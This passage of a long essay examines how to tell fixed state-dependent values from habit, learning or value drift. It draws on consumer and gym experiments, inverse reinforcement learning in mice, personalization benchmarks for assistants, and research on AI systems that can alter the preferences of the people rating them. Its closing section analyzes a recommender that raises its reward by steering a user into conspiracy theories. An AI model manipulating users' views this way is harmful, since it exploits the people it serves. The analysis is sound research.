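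Beliefs were also changing, and the method counts their effects as changes in taste. In 1984, 45.2% of more educated people and 39.8% of less educated people said that smoking causes heart disease. By 1996 the figures were 83.3% and 72.4%, so the gap had roughly doubled, to 11 points. (The paper also gives an overall figure of 25.8% for 1984, which can't be right for the same people if both groups were near 40% or above.) Adams and colleagues think the pattern suggests a link between health information and tastes, but leave testing this to later work.

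The heavy smokers' tastes barely seemed to change, which the researchers suggest reflects a genetic basis for nicotine addiction. A large habit stock would have much the same effect. In the delivery example, a loss of taste that lowered a from 0.1 to 0.05 would show up in the orders as slowly as the higher fee did. Some heavy smokers may therefore have liked cigarettes less and less for years while buying nearly as many.

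## Experiments and outside shocks that change people's circumstances

An analyst with purchase records has to wait for an interruption, such as a month without the delivery app, to learn whether a new pattern is a habit or something more lasting. Experimenters can create the interruption, and outside events such as storms sometimes cause one. In both cases, people's circumstances change for reasons unrelated to their values, and researchers see how much of the change in behavior remains after the old circumstances return.

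### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a company draws lots to pick half of its staff, who work late for two months and then go back to normal hours. Everyone starts out like the person in the delivery example, ordering in on 20% of calm evenings and 70% of busy ones. The other half keep their usual hours, so they show what would have happened without the late shifts, for instance because a new restaurant opened. Four explanations make these predictions for the group that worked late:

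| Explanation | During the late shifts | Calm evenings just after | Calm evenings years later | If the late shifts come back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed state-dependent values | 70% | 20% | 20% | 70% |
| A fading habit | 70%, then climbing | Above 20% | 20% | 70%, then climbing |
| Learning that delivered food is better than expected | 70%, then climbing | Above 20% | Above 20%, unless later meals disappoint | Above 70% from the first evening |
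| Value drift towards delivery | 70%, then climbing | Above 20% | Above 20% | Above 70% from the first evening |

Fixed values can be distinguished from the other three explanations as soon as the late shifts end. Telling a habit from learning or drift takes longer, because the stronger habit in the delivery example took 27 months to weaken by half. Learning and drift look the same in every column unless later meals are disappointing, so even a very long follow-up can't distinguish them without some measure of what people believe.

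### Hunger and empty shelves

Hunger is a convenient state to study because a meal soon reverses it. In Read and van Leeuwen's 1998 experiment on office workers' snacks, hunger expected at delivery raised the share of unhealthy choices by 33 percentage points on average, and hunger at the time of choosing raised it by 19. In Loewenstein and colleagues' formula, the bias α is the weight people give their current state when they predict their future preferences. If the share of unhealthy choices rises in proportion to predicted utility, which is a rough assumption, α is 19/(19 + 33), or about 0.37.

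It is implausible that lunch changed these workers' values. The experiment compared hungry workers with full ones, so it shows a shift in the group's choices but doesn't show one person's choices going back and forth. In longer studies, if people describe their future plans while they are still receiving a payment or living through a crisis, their answers will partly reflect those circumstances, so researchers should ask again once the payment or crisis is over.

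Hurricanes give a cleaner example of a forced choice. Americans in a storm's path stock up on bottled water, and some find their usual brand sold out and buy another. Levine and Seiler (2022), in *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice*, studied 14 hurricanes between 2006 and 2017. They compared 15,838 cases of a household in a county that had stocked up for a storm with 31,676 cases from counties at least 100 miles away. They tracked each household's purchases for 25 weeks on either side of the two weeks around the storm.

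VoxEU's *Identifying state dependence in brand choice*, a summary of the study, describes a large drop in brand loyalty during the hurricane weeks and no effect afterwards. Had the emergency purchases formed a habit, some of these households would have kept buying that brand for a while. The result matches the first row of the table, where tastes are fixed and the shortage is temporary.

Levine and Seiler also fitted a standard habit model to purchases of bottled water and found a clear habit effect. But the model's predicted response to a stock-out lies far outside the range that fits the hurricane data. They trust the hurricane data more because the standard model estimates habit from price discounts, which often come with advertising or a better spot on the shelf, and those can outlast the discount. The model also has to assume how tastes vary between households. Their argument is persuasive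 for water, and it is a reason to be wary of estimating habit for other groceries from price changes alone.

The hurricane study also has weaknesses. Levine and Seiler did not observe the shortages directly but inferred them from surges in demand and the brand switching that followed, and most households missed their usual brand only once. They mention a longer disruption with a different outcome. An earthquake in Chile damaged the factories of two leading beer brands, and shops ran short for several weeks. Figueroa and colleagues (2021) found that the two brands had lower market shares after the shortage, while smaller brands had gained. They interpret this as a shift in how drinkers valued the brands. Drinkers may instead have learned that they liked a beer they had never tried, or shops may have kept some of the shelf space for the smaller brands, in which case the old circumstances never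 fully returned.

### Paying people to go to the gym

Experimenters can also keep the change going for a month or more by paying for it. Charness and Gneezy (2009), in *Incentives to Exercise*, did this with students whose university gyms logged every visit. In Chicago, 120 students received a leaflet about the benefits of exercise. A third of them had nothing more to do, a third got $25 for going to the gym once in the following week, and a third got the $25 and then another $100 for eight more visits over four weeks. In San Diego, 156 of 168 students completed the study. There every group got the same $175, and the groups differed only in whether they had to visit the gym no times, once or eight times in a month. These are the average visits per week before the paid period and after it:

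| Required visits | Chicago, before | Chicago, after | San Diego, before | San Diego, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 1.10 |
| One | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Eight | 0.60 | 1.24 | 0.52 | 1.46 |

In both cities, the groups required to make eight visits gained about two-thirds of a visit a week compared with students who had no required visits. The one-visit groups gained little or nothing, so finding the locker room and getting past the first awkward visit wasn't enough. All of the gain came from students who had been going less than once a week. Those who already went regularly went slightly less often afterwards.

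The follow-up lasted seven weeks in Chicago and 13 in San Diego, until the academic year ended. The attendance of San Diego's new gym-goers had risen by 1.2 visits a week. A habit like the weaker one in the delivery example would have lost more than half of that gain in 13 weeks, and the records show no such drop. The stronger habit would have lost about 7%, or less than a tenth of a visit a week, which is smaller than the statistically insignificant decline in the data. So the follow-up was long enough to make a quick-fading habit unlikely, but much too short to tell a slow-fading one from value drift. Charness and Gneezy favor habit as the explanation but concede that they can't readily reject others.

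As with the survey panels, nobody can tell which individuals changed. In San Diego, 24 of the 60 students in the eight-visit group increased their attendance by more than one visit a week. But so did 13% of the students with no required visits, which suggests that about eight of the 24 would have done so anyway.

Acland and Levy (2014), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, repeated the experiment at Berkeley with a longer follow-up. They analyzed 111 people who did not exercise regularly, 54 of whom could earn $100 by going twice a week for a month. The offer raised attendance by 1.4 visits a week while it lasted. They reported that attendance stayed 0.19 visits a week higher over the next eight weeks, and that most of this increase had disappeared after the four-week winter break, when hardly anyone went to the gym.

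That result would have been useful, because the break should end a habit but leave a lesson or a friendship intact. But *Comment on "Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance"* (März, 2019) showed that Acland and Levy had misreported their estimates, and that the correct ones do not confirm any habit effect. On the corrected figures, the Berkeley participants look like people with fixed values who went to the gym when paid to, though a study of 111 people could easily miss a small lasting gain in attendance.

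Most other attempts have turned out like Berkeley's. In *Incentives, Commitments, and Habit Formation in Exercise*, Royer, Stehr and Sydnor paid workers at a Fortune 500 company to use the company gym. The workers responded strongly to the payments, but the long-run effects were modest at best. *Can Financial Incentives Help People Trying to Establish New Habits?* tested payments on 836 new gym members and found a moderate effect while the payments lasted and no effect on later visits. Charness and Gneezy's students therefore look like the exception, and anyone citing them as proof that a month of exercise changes people should also cite these other studies.

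### The handwashing that came back

Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2022) studied handwashing in rural West Bengal, India, for long enough that the seasons repeated, and the result would have looked quite different if the study had stopped earlier. They gave every household a soap dispenser. One group got only the dispenser, a second also got regular reports on how often they washed before dinner, and a third got the reports plus a ticket for each day they washed, which they could exchange for household goods. The study covered 2,943 households in 105 villages, according to Science News' *Small bribes may help people build healthy handwashing habits*.

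A hidden sensor in each dispenser recorded the time of every press. When the tickets and reports stopped, surveyors told families that the sensor was off, though it kept recording. Because families believed this, they were not washing just to have it recorded. Ethics boards had approved the deception.

The next table shows the share of dinners at which someone used the soap in the ticket households, minus the share in households with only a dispenser.

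| Period | Lead of the ticket households |
|---|---|
| While they earned tickets | 26 points (62% against 36%) |
| First month afterwards | 22.5 points |
| Second and third months | 12 points |
| Some months later | None |
| Nine months afterwards, in the next cold season | 16 points |

The first and fourth rows come from the American Economic Association's *Making healthy practices habitual* (2022), the second and third from an early draft of the study, *Habit Formation and Rational Addiction* (2017), and the last from Science News. The Association also reports that in the second winter the ticket households washed nearly twice as often as the others. With a lead of 16 points, that implies rates of very roughly 33% and 17%, so both groups were washing much less than in the first winter.

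The tickets had a lasting effect, but only in a particular state. The effect reappeared in the second winter, so a researcher who stopped when the lead reached zero would have missed it. Hussam suggests that sniffling children remind parents to use the soap.

The simple habit model can't produce this sequence, because in that model past behavior matters only through a single stock of habit. Once the two groups behave alike in the same season, their stocks must be equal, and a new winter should affect them equally. The model could still fit if so few people washed in the warm months that a remaining difference in habit didn't show. Otherwise the tickets must have caused a lasting change whose effect depends on the season, such as a habit tied to the sight of a runny nose, a belief that soap prevents colds, or a change in how people rank washing against not bothering when illness is around.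 The last would be value drift confined to one state.

Hussam and colleagues argue against learning as the explanation. Nearly all families already rinsed their hands before meals and all of them owned soap, so there was little technique to learn, and everyone had two weeks to get used to the dispenser. Households whose children's health improved more were also no more likely to keep washing. This last test is weaker evidence than it seems, because parents could learn only from improvements they noticed, and the same draft reports that mothers often didn't know whether their children had had loose stools. It would have been more direct to ask parents whether they thought soap prevented colds, both before the tickets and in the second winter.

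The study's best evidence for habit came from before the reports started. Surveyors told some households, chosen by lottery, that they would begin to get reports about two months after receiving the dispenser. In the last three weeks before the reports were due, these households washed at 39% more dinners than households that expected no change. People have a reason to start early if they know that washing today makes washing easier next month, but not if their values will change only later. The announcement could also have worked as a reminder, although the same surveyors visited other households too, and households expecting their tickets to triple did not wash more in advance. Hussam and colleagues explain this difference by noting that the extra tickets had little effect even once they arrived, so there was little to prepare for.

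### Moving to another part of the country

The longest-lasting effects in this line of research come from people who moved house. The dominant brand of a product varies a good deal across the United States, so most people may buy Maxwell House coffee in one city and Folgers in another. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012) combined shopping records with information on where people had lived to see how much movers keep the brand preferences of their old region.

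About 60% of the gap between the old region and the new one closes as soon as people move. Suppose that, of all purchases of the two coffees, Maxwell House accounts for 80% in the old region and 30% in the new one. The average mover then drops from 80% to 50% straight away. A conference summary by MSI (2023), the Marketing Science Institute, gives a half-life of 27 years for the rest of the gap, so it would take 27 years to get from 50% to 40%. (The summary also says that 60% of *consumers* switched to the local favorite, which is a different claim. The gap would close by the same amount if every mover bought the local brand somewhat more often.)

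Fixed values would produce the immediate drop in someone who faces new prices, new advertising and different shelves. The remaining difference between movers and lifelong residents depends on the movers' past, since both groups now shop in the same stores. An earlier version of *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* reports that experiences from 50 years ago still have a significant effect on purchases. The long-run figures come from comparing people who moved at different times in their lives, not from tracking shoppers for 50 years, so they assume that earlier and later movers are otherwise alike. Moving is partly a choice, but few people move because of their brand preferences.

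With a half-life of 27 years, about 2.5% of the remaining gap closes each year. At that speed, a fading habit would look nearly the same as a lasting change in taste for the rest of a person's life. This also explains why the results for movers and hurricane households needn't contradict each other. At this rate, a single week with an unfamiliar brand would close about 0.05% of the gap, which no study would detect. Several weeks would close less than 1%, so if beer drinkers change as slowly as coffee drinkers, habit can't explain what happened in Chile.

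People who later move back would tell us more, because their old circumstances return. Suppose purchases are 60% the local pattern and 40% a personal taste that slowly adjusts to wherever the person lives. After 27 years away, the personal part has moved halfway from 80% to 30%, reaching 55%. Back home, the mover would buy Maxwell House 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 55% = 70% of the time, compared with 80% for neighbors who never left. If nothing about the person had changed, the figure would be 80% from the first shopping trip. The ten-point gap would measure the remaining effect of the years away, but not show what kind of change it was. In slides presenting the study, Bronnenberg and colleagues list habit, learning, advertising and the influence of other people as possible sources of brand preferences.

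### Measurements that could narrow it down

When an effect lasts, an extra measurement can often rule out one of its possible causes:

| Possible cause | Measurement | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| New beliefs | Give the comparison group the same facts | The comparison group catches up |
| New skills | Train the comparison group, or time people at the task | The comparison group catches up, or the lasting effect is largest in people who got faster |
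| New friends | Note when companions leave | Attendance drops when they do |
| A slow habit | Force a long break, then resume | The effect is smaller after the break |
| Fewer lapses of memory | Remind both groups | The groups become alike |

In their gym study, Charness and Gneezy gave everyone the same leaflet, so facts about the health benefits of exercise can't explain why one group did better. Acland and Levy suggest that people may instead learn by going that exercise is more rewarding than they thought, or make friends at the gym. Card-swipe logs could help test the friendship explanation, since they show who regularly arrives together and whether the others keep coming after one graduates.

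Whether people discover a taste for exercise by going is harder to test, because a leaflet can't convey what a month of exercise feels like. If people are learning about a taste they always had, some should be disappointed and go less than before, whereas habit formation gives no one that reason to go less. But the students who responded to the payments had hardly been going at all beforehand, so any who were disappointed could hardly go less. A better test would recruit people who go about once a week, have gone only a few times so far, and are still unsure whether they like it.

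Forgetting deserves more attention than it usually gets, because remembering more often can change people's behavior without changing what they want. *Experimental evidence of limited attention at the gym* found that weekly email reminders raised gym visits by 13%, and that the increase persisted in the three months after the emails stopped. It attributes this to a mix of limited attention and habit. The handwashing study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *Handwashing and Habit Formation*, describes a plan to attach alarm clocks set for dinnertime to the dispensers of randomly chosen households six months in. If the alarm raised handwashing in households with only a dispenser to the level of those that had earned tickets, people had probably learned to remember the soap by earning tickets.

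Researchers need to observe what people do later, because people's predictions of their own behavior can be far off. Right after a month of being paid to go to the gym, Acland and Levy's participants predicted two to four times as many visits as they went on to make.

Even when a behavior returns completely to its old level, other changes may go unnoticed, because researchers have usually watched only that one behavior. The hurricane households went back to their old brand of water, but they may have become more cautious or more attached to their neighbors, and neither change would show in their choice of water. Gym records are limited in the same way, since someone who stops going may have taken up running, and someone who starts going may have given it up. Charness and Gneezy partly addressed this by weighing and measuring the San Diego students. After 20 weeks, those with eight required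 visits had lost 0.3 kilograms on average and those with none had gained 0.6. The difference is about what the extra visits would burn off if the students had changed nothing else, which suggests that they hadn't simply moved their exercise indoors.

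## Algorithms that infer changing goals from behavior

Experiments can separate a change in circumstances from a change in values by restoring the old circumstances. For most behavior, however, there is only a record of what someone did. Computer scientists have written algorithms that try to infer from such a record what goals a person or animal had and when those goals changed.

The basic method is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with observed behavior and looks for a reward function that would make it sensible. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behavior that earns the highest total reward under a given reward function. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) traces the idea of modeling people and animals with the inverse method to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In a well-known early application, engineers inferred a reward function from an expert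 and used it to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced maneuvers.

For a mouse in a maze, the procedure runs like this:

1. Guess a reward for every place in the maze.
2. Score each possible move by the reward it leads to, now and later, with later rewards counting for less.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities with the Boltzmann rule.
4. Compare these probabilities with the moves the mouse made, adjust the rewards to make those moves likelier, and repeat.

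Many reward functions fit the same behavior equally well. For example, adding the same amount to the reward in every state doesn't change the predicted behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that the inferred reward also depends on the assumed planner. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that if the reward can differ at every moment, it is ambiguous at each one. Researchers therefore have to assume something about how rewards change.

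### Goals that slide and goals that switch

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, assumed that goals change gradually. In their model an animal has a few "goal maps", each of which gives every place a fixed reward, and only the weights on the maps change:

- reward of a place at time t = w₁(t) × map₁(place) + w₂(t) × map₂(place)
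- w(t) = w(t − 1) + a small random step.

The algorithm alternates between improving the maps with the weights fixed and improving the weights with the maps fixed. Using maps and weights greatly reduces how many numbers it has to estimate. For a maze with 127 places and a run of 20 moves, a separate reward for each place at each move would require 2,540 numbers, but two maps and their weights require only 294.

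The team applied the method to mice that had moved freely through such a maze in the dark for seven hours. For ten thirsty mice with access to a water port, the algorithm inferred two maps, one with high reward at the port and the other with high reward at the entrance, which led home. The weight on the water map started high but fell, and after about six seconds home became more rewarding than the port. For ten other mice that were not thirsty, the algorithm inferred a home map and an "explore" map with high reward across much of the maze.

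*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) assumes instead that an animal is always in one of a few modes, each with its own reward map, and switches abruptly between them. Its method, SWIRL, starts from a rough guess at the maps and estimates how likely each mode was at each moment. It then re-estimates the chances of switching, as well as each mode's map from the moments when the animal was probably in that mode, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

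SWIRL also accounts for history in two ways. The chance of switching goals can depend on where the animal is, since a mouse that has just reached the water is likely to want something else next. The reward for a place can also depend on where the animal was a moment earlier. The water port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse gained little by staying. In SWIRL's "explore" mode, the inferred reward for a mouse at the port was 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying.

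Both additions improved predictions of maze runs that Ke and colleagues had held back from the fitting. In a second dataset, of mice wandering an empty arena, predictions got worse when rewards depended on the previous step. Ke and colleagues suspect this happened because they had merged repeats of the same behavior when preparing the data, which blurred the time between steps. Both teams tested their methods on simulations and mice, but not on people.

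Neither method detects value drift. A mouse that seeks water when thirsty and goes home after drinking has fixed state-dependent values, and thirst is the hidden state. Ashwood and colleagues likewise attribute the changing weights to thirst, satiation and fatigue. Drift would mean that the mouse came to want something else when just as thirsty, and there is no reason to expect that over a single night.

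### One change and many returns

Suppose an app records the share of evenings on which someone ordered dinner in six successive quarters, but nothing about their calendar. Here are two invented records:

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change | 20% | 20% | 45% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Repeated returns | 20% | 70% | 20% | 70% | 20% | 70% |

Both models fit the record by assuming a single change. Either the weight on convenience rose over two quarters and then stayed constant, or the person switched goals halfway through the third quarter, which would also give 45%.

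The record with repeated returns is much harder to explain by gradual drift. A random walk has no tendency to return to earlier levels, so each return is a coincidence. Suppose the log-odds of ordering typically move by 2.2 a quarter, which is the distance between 20% and 70%. The chance of moving from 70% to within ten points of 20% is then about 14%, and the chance of moving from 20% to within ten points of 70% is about 10%. The record contains two returns of each kind, and the chance of all four is about 1 in 5,000. No other step size makes them much more likely. If the person instead alternates between two fixed sets of goals, all four rates will land that close nearly nine times in ten.

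A return to earlier goals is evidence that a person has a small set of recurring goals, and recurring goals behave exactly like fixed values with a hidden state. That state might be the season, if the person works in a seasonal trade. A record with only one change could reflect a permanent new job with unchanged values or real drift, and a better algorithm can't tell which, because the data contain no return.

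### Better predictions, doubtful explanations

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, ran a switching model and Ashwood's gradual model on the same maze data. They found that the switching model predicted the mice's behavior better, and suggest that natural goals change in steps.

That may be right, but the two models also differed in how they solved for the rewards, and in a simulation Zhu and colleagues' method predicted better even when both models had a single fixed goal. With the mice, the switching model gained more than its rival as the number of goals went up, so switching probably accounts for part of the advantage.

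Abrupt changes can also look gradual when averaged. If ten mice turn for home at ten different seconds, the share still heading for water falls smoothly, even though each mouse switched instantly. Ashwood's method fits one set of weights to all the runs together, so it would find a smooth curve whether the individual switches were abrupt or gradual.

A different experiment in the same paper shows how a model can predict well and still mislabel what it has found. Nine mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the water moved to the other spout once a mouse was choosing correctly most of the time. The algorithm described the mice with three reward functions, which Zhu and colleagues call intentions:

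| Intention | What the mouse did | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Stayed after getting water, switched after missing it | 86% |
| Disengaged | Stayed after getting water, chose at random after missing it | 64% |
| Exploration | Switched sides whatever had happened | 56% |

Models with several intentions predicted the choices much better than a model with one. But these mice were short of water throughout, and it's hard to believe they stopped wanting it for a few trials. "Exploration" mostly appeared just after the water had moved, when a mouse had reason to doubt what it knew. A change in belief or attention explains this at least as well as a change in goal. The algorithm rules out that explanation by assuming that the mouse always pursues its current reward in the same way.

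### Tastes or buses in Santiago

El Zarwi, Vij and Walker (2017) applied a switching model to people in *Modeling and Forecasting the Evolution of Preferences over Time*. In February 2007, Santiago, Chile, replaced its bus network overnight with a system called Transantiago, in which short feeder routes took passengers to the metro. University employees in a panel study reported how they got to work on each day of one week, first two months before the change and then three more times by October 2008. El Zarwi and colleagues analyzed responses from the 220 people who answered in all four waves.

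The hidden Markov model assigns each person to one of several groups, or "preference states", at each wave and estimates the chance of moving from one group to another by the next wave. The groups differ in how sensitive their members are to travel time, cost and transfers, and in which ways to travel they consider.

| Group | What its members consider | December 2006 | October 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
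| Drivers | Everything, though they mostly drive | 36% | 40% |
| Bus users | Only the bus | 39% | 20% |
| Bus-metro users | Bus, metro or both | 14% | 24% |
| Car-metro users | Car, metro or both | 11% | 16% |

El Zarwi and colleagues conclude that preferences changed, particularly after the reform. But their model defines bus users as people who consider only the bus, so it can't represent a bus user who responds to worse service by switching to something else. Suppose Transantiago cut a woman's direct line, and she now takes a feeder bus and then the metro because that has become the quickest way to work. Her ranking of routes may be unchanged, but the model has to move her to another group, which counts as a change in preferences.

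In the model, travel times, costs and transfers can influence who changes group, so the new system can be the cause of those changes. The model leaves out crowding and unreliability, which were among the main complaints. On some metro routes, trains carried five or six passengers per square meter at peak hours.

The evidence that the groups differ in their tastes is also weak. For bus users, the estimated effects of travel time, walking, waiting and cost are all statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that a bus user would pay about seven US cents to save an hour.

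Changes between the later waves are better candidates for drift, because Transantiago was in place for all of them. Nearly 40% of people changed group between any two successive waves, and about 30% of bus users and bus-metro users became drivers each time. But each wave covers at most five commutes, so a borrowed car or a child to drop off that week could put someone in a different group without any change in what they want.

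The old bus network never came back, so Santiago resembles the record with one change. Comparing commuters with each other would help more than following them for longer. If people whose bus was still as direct, quick and empty as before also stopped taking it, a change in service could not be the reason, and a change in tastes or beliefs would be more plausible.

El Zarwi and colleagues also forecast three further waves and got different results from simpler models that ignore people's past. In a scenario with faster buses, for example, they predicted that 21% of trips would be by bus, while the simpler models gave 23% and 26%. They argue that this difference demonstrates the value of their approach, but they had no later waves to check the forecasts against. Even an accurate forecast would not have shown that tastes had changed, since people who lost their direct bus would keep taking the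 metro as long as the new routes lasted.

### Giving recent behavior more weight

A simpler way to deal with change is to give old data less weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) does this for language models. Developers often train these models on comparisons in which someone has picked the better of two answers, and they usually weight every comparison equally. Son and colleagues instead multiply each comparison's weight by γ, a number just below 1, for every time step that has passed. When γ is 0.95, as in several of their experiments, a comparison loses half its weight in 13 or 14 steps and has 8% left after 50.

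They tested this on a version of Llama 2, with simulated changes over 100 time steps. In one test, software that scores answers stood in for the person choosing between them, and they replaced it with different scoring software partway through. When most preferences flipped and the change came late, ordinary training mainly learned the old preferences, and recency weighting was up to 20 percentage points more accurate at predicting the current ones. In another test, the simulated opinions gradually shifted from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Recency weighting was more than 60% accurate, compared with about 55% for ordinary training. When preferences stayed the same, recency weighting did no worse than ordinary training.

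None of these tests included a return to an earlier state, a situation that recency weighting handles badly. Suppose someone orders dinner on 20% of evenings during 80 calm weeks, then on 70% during 20 busy weeks, and then work calms down and the rate returns to 20%. With γ at 0.95 a week, the busy weeks carry about 65% of the total weight, so the forecast for the next week is 52%. Weighting all 100 weeks equally gives 30%, which is closer to the true rate. The recency-weighted forecast would take another 37 calm weeks to come within five points of it. Someone who had recorded which weeks were busy would forecast 20% immediately.

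Discounting also wastes data when preferences haven't changed. With a discount factor of 0.95, an average over even a very long record is only as precise as an equally weighted average of the latest 39 observations. In theory, the loss can be even greater. Son and colleagues prove an upper bound on their method's error that shrinks with the fourth root of the amount of data, while the usual bound for unchanging preferences shrinks with the square root. Halving their bound therefore takes 16 times as much data, instead of four times. They also assume that the analyst knows in advance the maximum amount preferences could have changed.

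Son and colleagues also added the date to each prompt, but this hardly helped. That isn't surprising, because a date shows how old a preference is but not whether the circumstances behind it still hold.

Some evidence from real records supports favoring recent behavior. *WASP* (2026) found that in Amazon product reviews and researchers' abstracts, two texts by the same person were less alike the further apart they were in time. A language model also predicted a person's next texts best from their most recent ones. Keswani and colleagues found that predictions got worse with time for some of the people choosing kidney patients. But a parent who reviewed prams in 2019 and bicycles in 2025 could produce the same pattern without any change in taste.

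### Testing whether assistants keep up

AI assistants that remember past conversations face the same problem with every user. If someone who used to like long explanations asks for a short one, the assistant has to decide whether to replace the old preference, restrict it to certain situations, or disregard the request in later conversations. Researchers have built a series of tests of how assistants make this choice since 2025.

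*Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) introduced PersonaMem, a test in which 20 invented people talk to a chatbot over many sessions while events in their lives change their preferences. The chatbot must then give advice that suits the person at that point. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) reports that even the best language models of the time struggled with these changes. It also extends the test to more than 1,000 invented people, who mostly reveal their preferences indirectly.

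Later tests differ a good deal in the kinds of change they include:

| Test | Preferences that change | Preferences that depend on context |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaMem | Life events alter a person's profile | Partly: each preference belongs to a type of task |
| PersonaMem-v3 | They strengthen, fade, narrow or reverse | Partly: some interests end with a trip or purchase |
| HorizonBench | A life event implies a new preference before the user mentions it | Not a separate category |
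| WASP's film test | New ratings reverse or confirm a taste in a genre | No, but tastes in other genres must survive the update |
| MemPABench | They change after events | Yes |
| CAPTURE | They change suddenly, gradually or back and forth | Yes: two opposite preferences can both be current |

The right-hand column matters because a crude strategy can do well without it. An assistant that always acts on the latest preference it has heard will be right every time if new preferences only ever replace old ones. But if the user wants short answers at work and long ones at home, and the test covers both equally often, it will be right half the time. By contrast, an assistant that ties every preference to the situation in which it came up will keep giving long answers at home after the user has stopped wanting them anywhere.

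*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) introduced MemPABench, a benchmark that covers both kinds of preference. The assistant has to learn from users' reactions how they want it to behave. None of the four memory systems tested could reliably follow users' changing preferences with any of the four language models used.

*HorizonBench* (2026) links its models' mistakes to a known tendency of language models to favor earlier evidence over newer context. Recency weighting has the opposite weakness, so simply telling an assistant to trust newer information might improve its score on the benchmark but make it worse at handling a return to old circumstances.

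A fair test must also include people who don't change. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), about 10% of simulated users don't change at all, so an assistant can't do well by inferring drift in every user. Some others change so slightly that the old preference remains valid alongside the new one. *PairPref* (2026) addresses the prior question of whether a remembered preference should affect the answer at all.

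Most of these users are invented, and their preferences change according to a script. In May 2026, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still noted a lack of long-term real-world tests, and asked how a system could tell a passing interest in a new hobby from an expert's settled way of working. In August, *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) provided dated records of real people's online activity. It treats a single contradiction as noise and a repeated one as a possible change. This is sensible for occasional slips, but a busy month can also produce repeated contradictions when a person's underlying preferences haven't changed.

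An assistant can score well on any of these tests by giving suitable answers for the wrong reason. Suppose a user wants brief replies during a two-week trip. An assistant that concludes "this person now prefers brief replies" will answer suitably for the whole two weeks, and so will one that concludes "this person prefers brief replies when traveling". Their replies will differ only once the user gets home, so a test has to continue after the trip to tell them apart.

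*CAPTURE* (2026) comes closest to checking the explanation itself. It used 480 simulated users as well as sessions in which real people talked to an assistant and then classified each inferred preference as genuine, temporary, context-specific or incorrect. Researchers can use these labels to count how often a system updates its memory when it shouldn't. However, the labels are only as accurate as people's knowledge of themselves. At the end of a session, nobody has yet seen whether a new preference will last, and the Berkeley gym-goers' overestimates of their future visits suggest that people are poor at predicting this.

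## How AI systems should respond to changing preferences

Even if an assistant knew exactly how and when a user's preferences had changed, it might not know whether to serve the old preferences, the new ones or some mixture. The assistant's own behavior might have caused the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem separately from the problem of detecting change. It assumes the AI already knows how the person would rate every action in every frame of mind, and how each action would alter that frame of mind.

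Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step to earn reward. They replace its single fixed reward function with a family of functions. Each one, written R_θ(s, a, s′), gives the score that a person in frame of mind θ assigns to action a when it turns situation s into situation s′. The action can also change θ, so the AI partly controls the frame of mind of the person rating it.

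θ covers anything inside the person that affects the ratings, including moods, appetites and mistaken beliefs as well as values. Carroll and colleagues think that being full or learning a new fact generally shouldn't count as a change in what someone wants, but existing methods for learning rewards pick these things up anyway. A change in θ may therefore be value drift or a passing state, and the mathematics is the same for both.

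### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a recommender system either shows Bob conspiracy theories or leaves him alone. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and leaving him alone returns him to his original views. These are his ratings of each step:

| Who is rating | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | +10 | −100 |
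| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Each row also covers times when Bob doesn't hold that view. The original Bob objects to seeing conspiracies even at a time when he would have come to enjoy them. Over three steps, starting from his original views, the totals depend on who does the rating:

| What the system does | Bob as he is at each step | Original Bob throughout | Conspiracy theorist throughout |
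|---|---|---|---|
| Always leaves him alone | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 30 | −300 |
| Always shows conspiracies | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | −300 | 300 |

A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings, each counted as he gives it at the time, will show him conspiracies. Over H steps this earns 100H − 200, against 10H for leaving him alone, so it scores higher when H is at least 3. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize long-run engagement have roughly this objective, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. They also prove a more general result about a person who has two possible frames of mind and can't return to the first after changing to the second. A system that looks far enough ahead will cause the change if the person's long-run average rating can be higher after it than it could ever be without it.

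One obvious fix is to judge everything by Bob's initial ratings. The system then leaves him alone if he starts out with his original views. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when it learned his ratings, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and will draw him back in if he loses interest by chance. Retraining the system on his latest ratings may not help, because by then he is asking for more conspiracy theories.

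### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, some of which they devised themselves:

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Favors moving people to views that are easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to the whole history | Ignores every earlier objection |
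| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in the starting view, or push people away from it |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how preferences evolve | Often leaves the AI almost nothing it may do |
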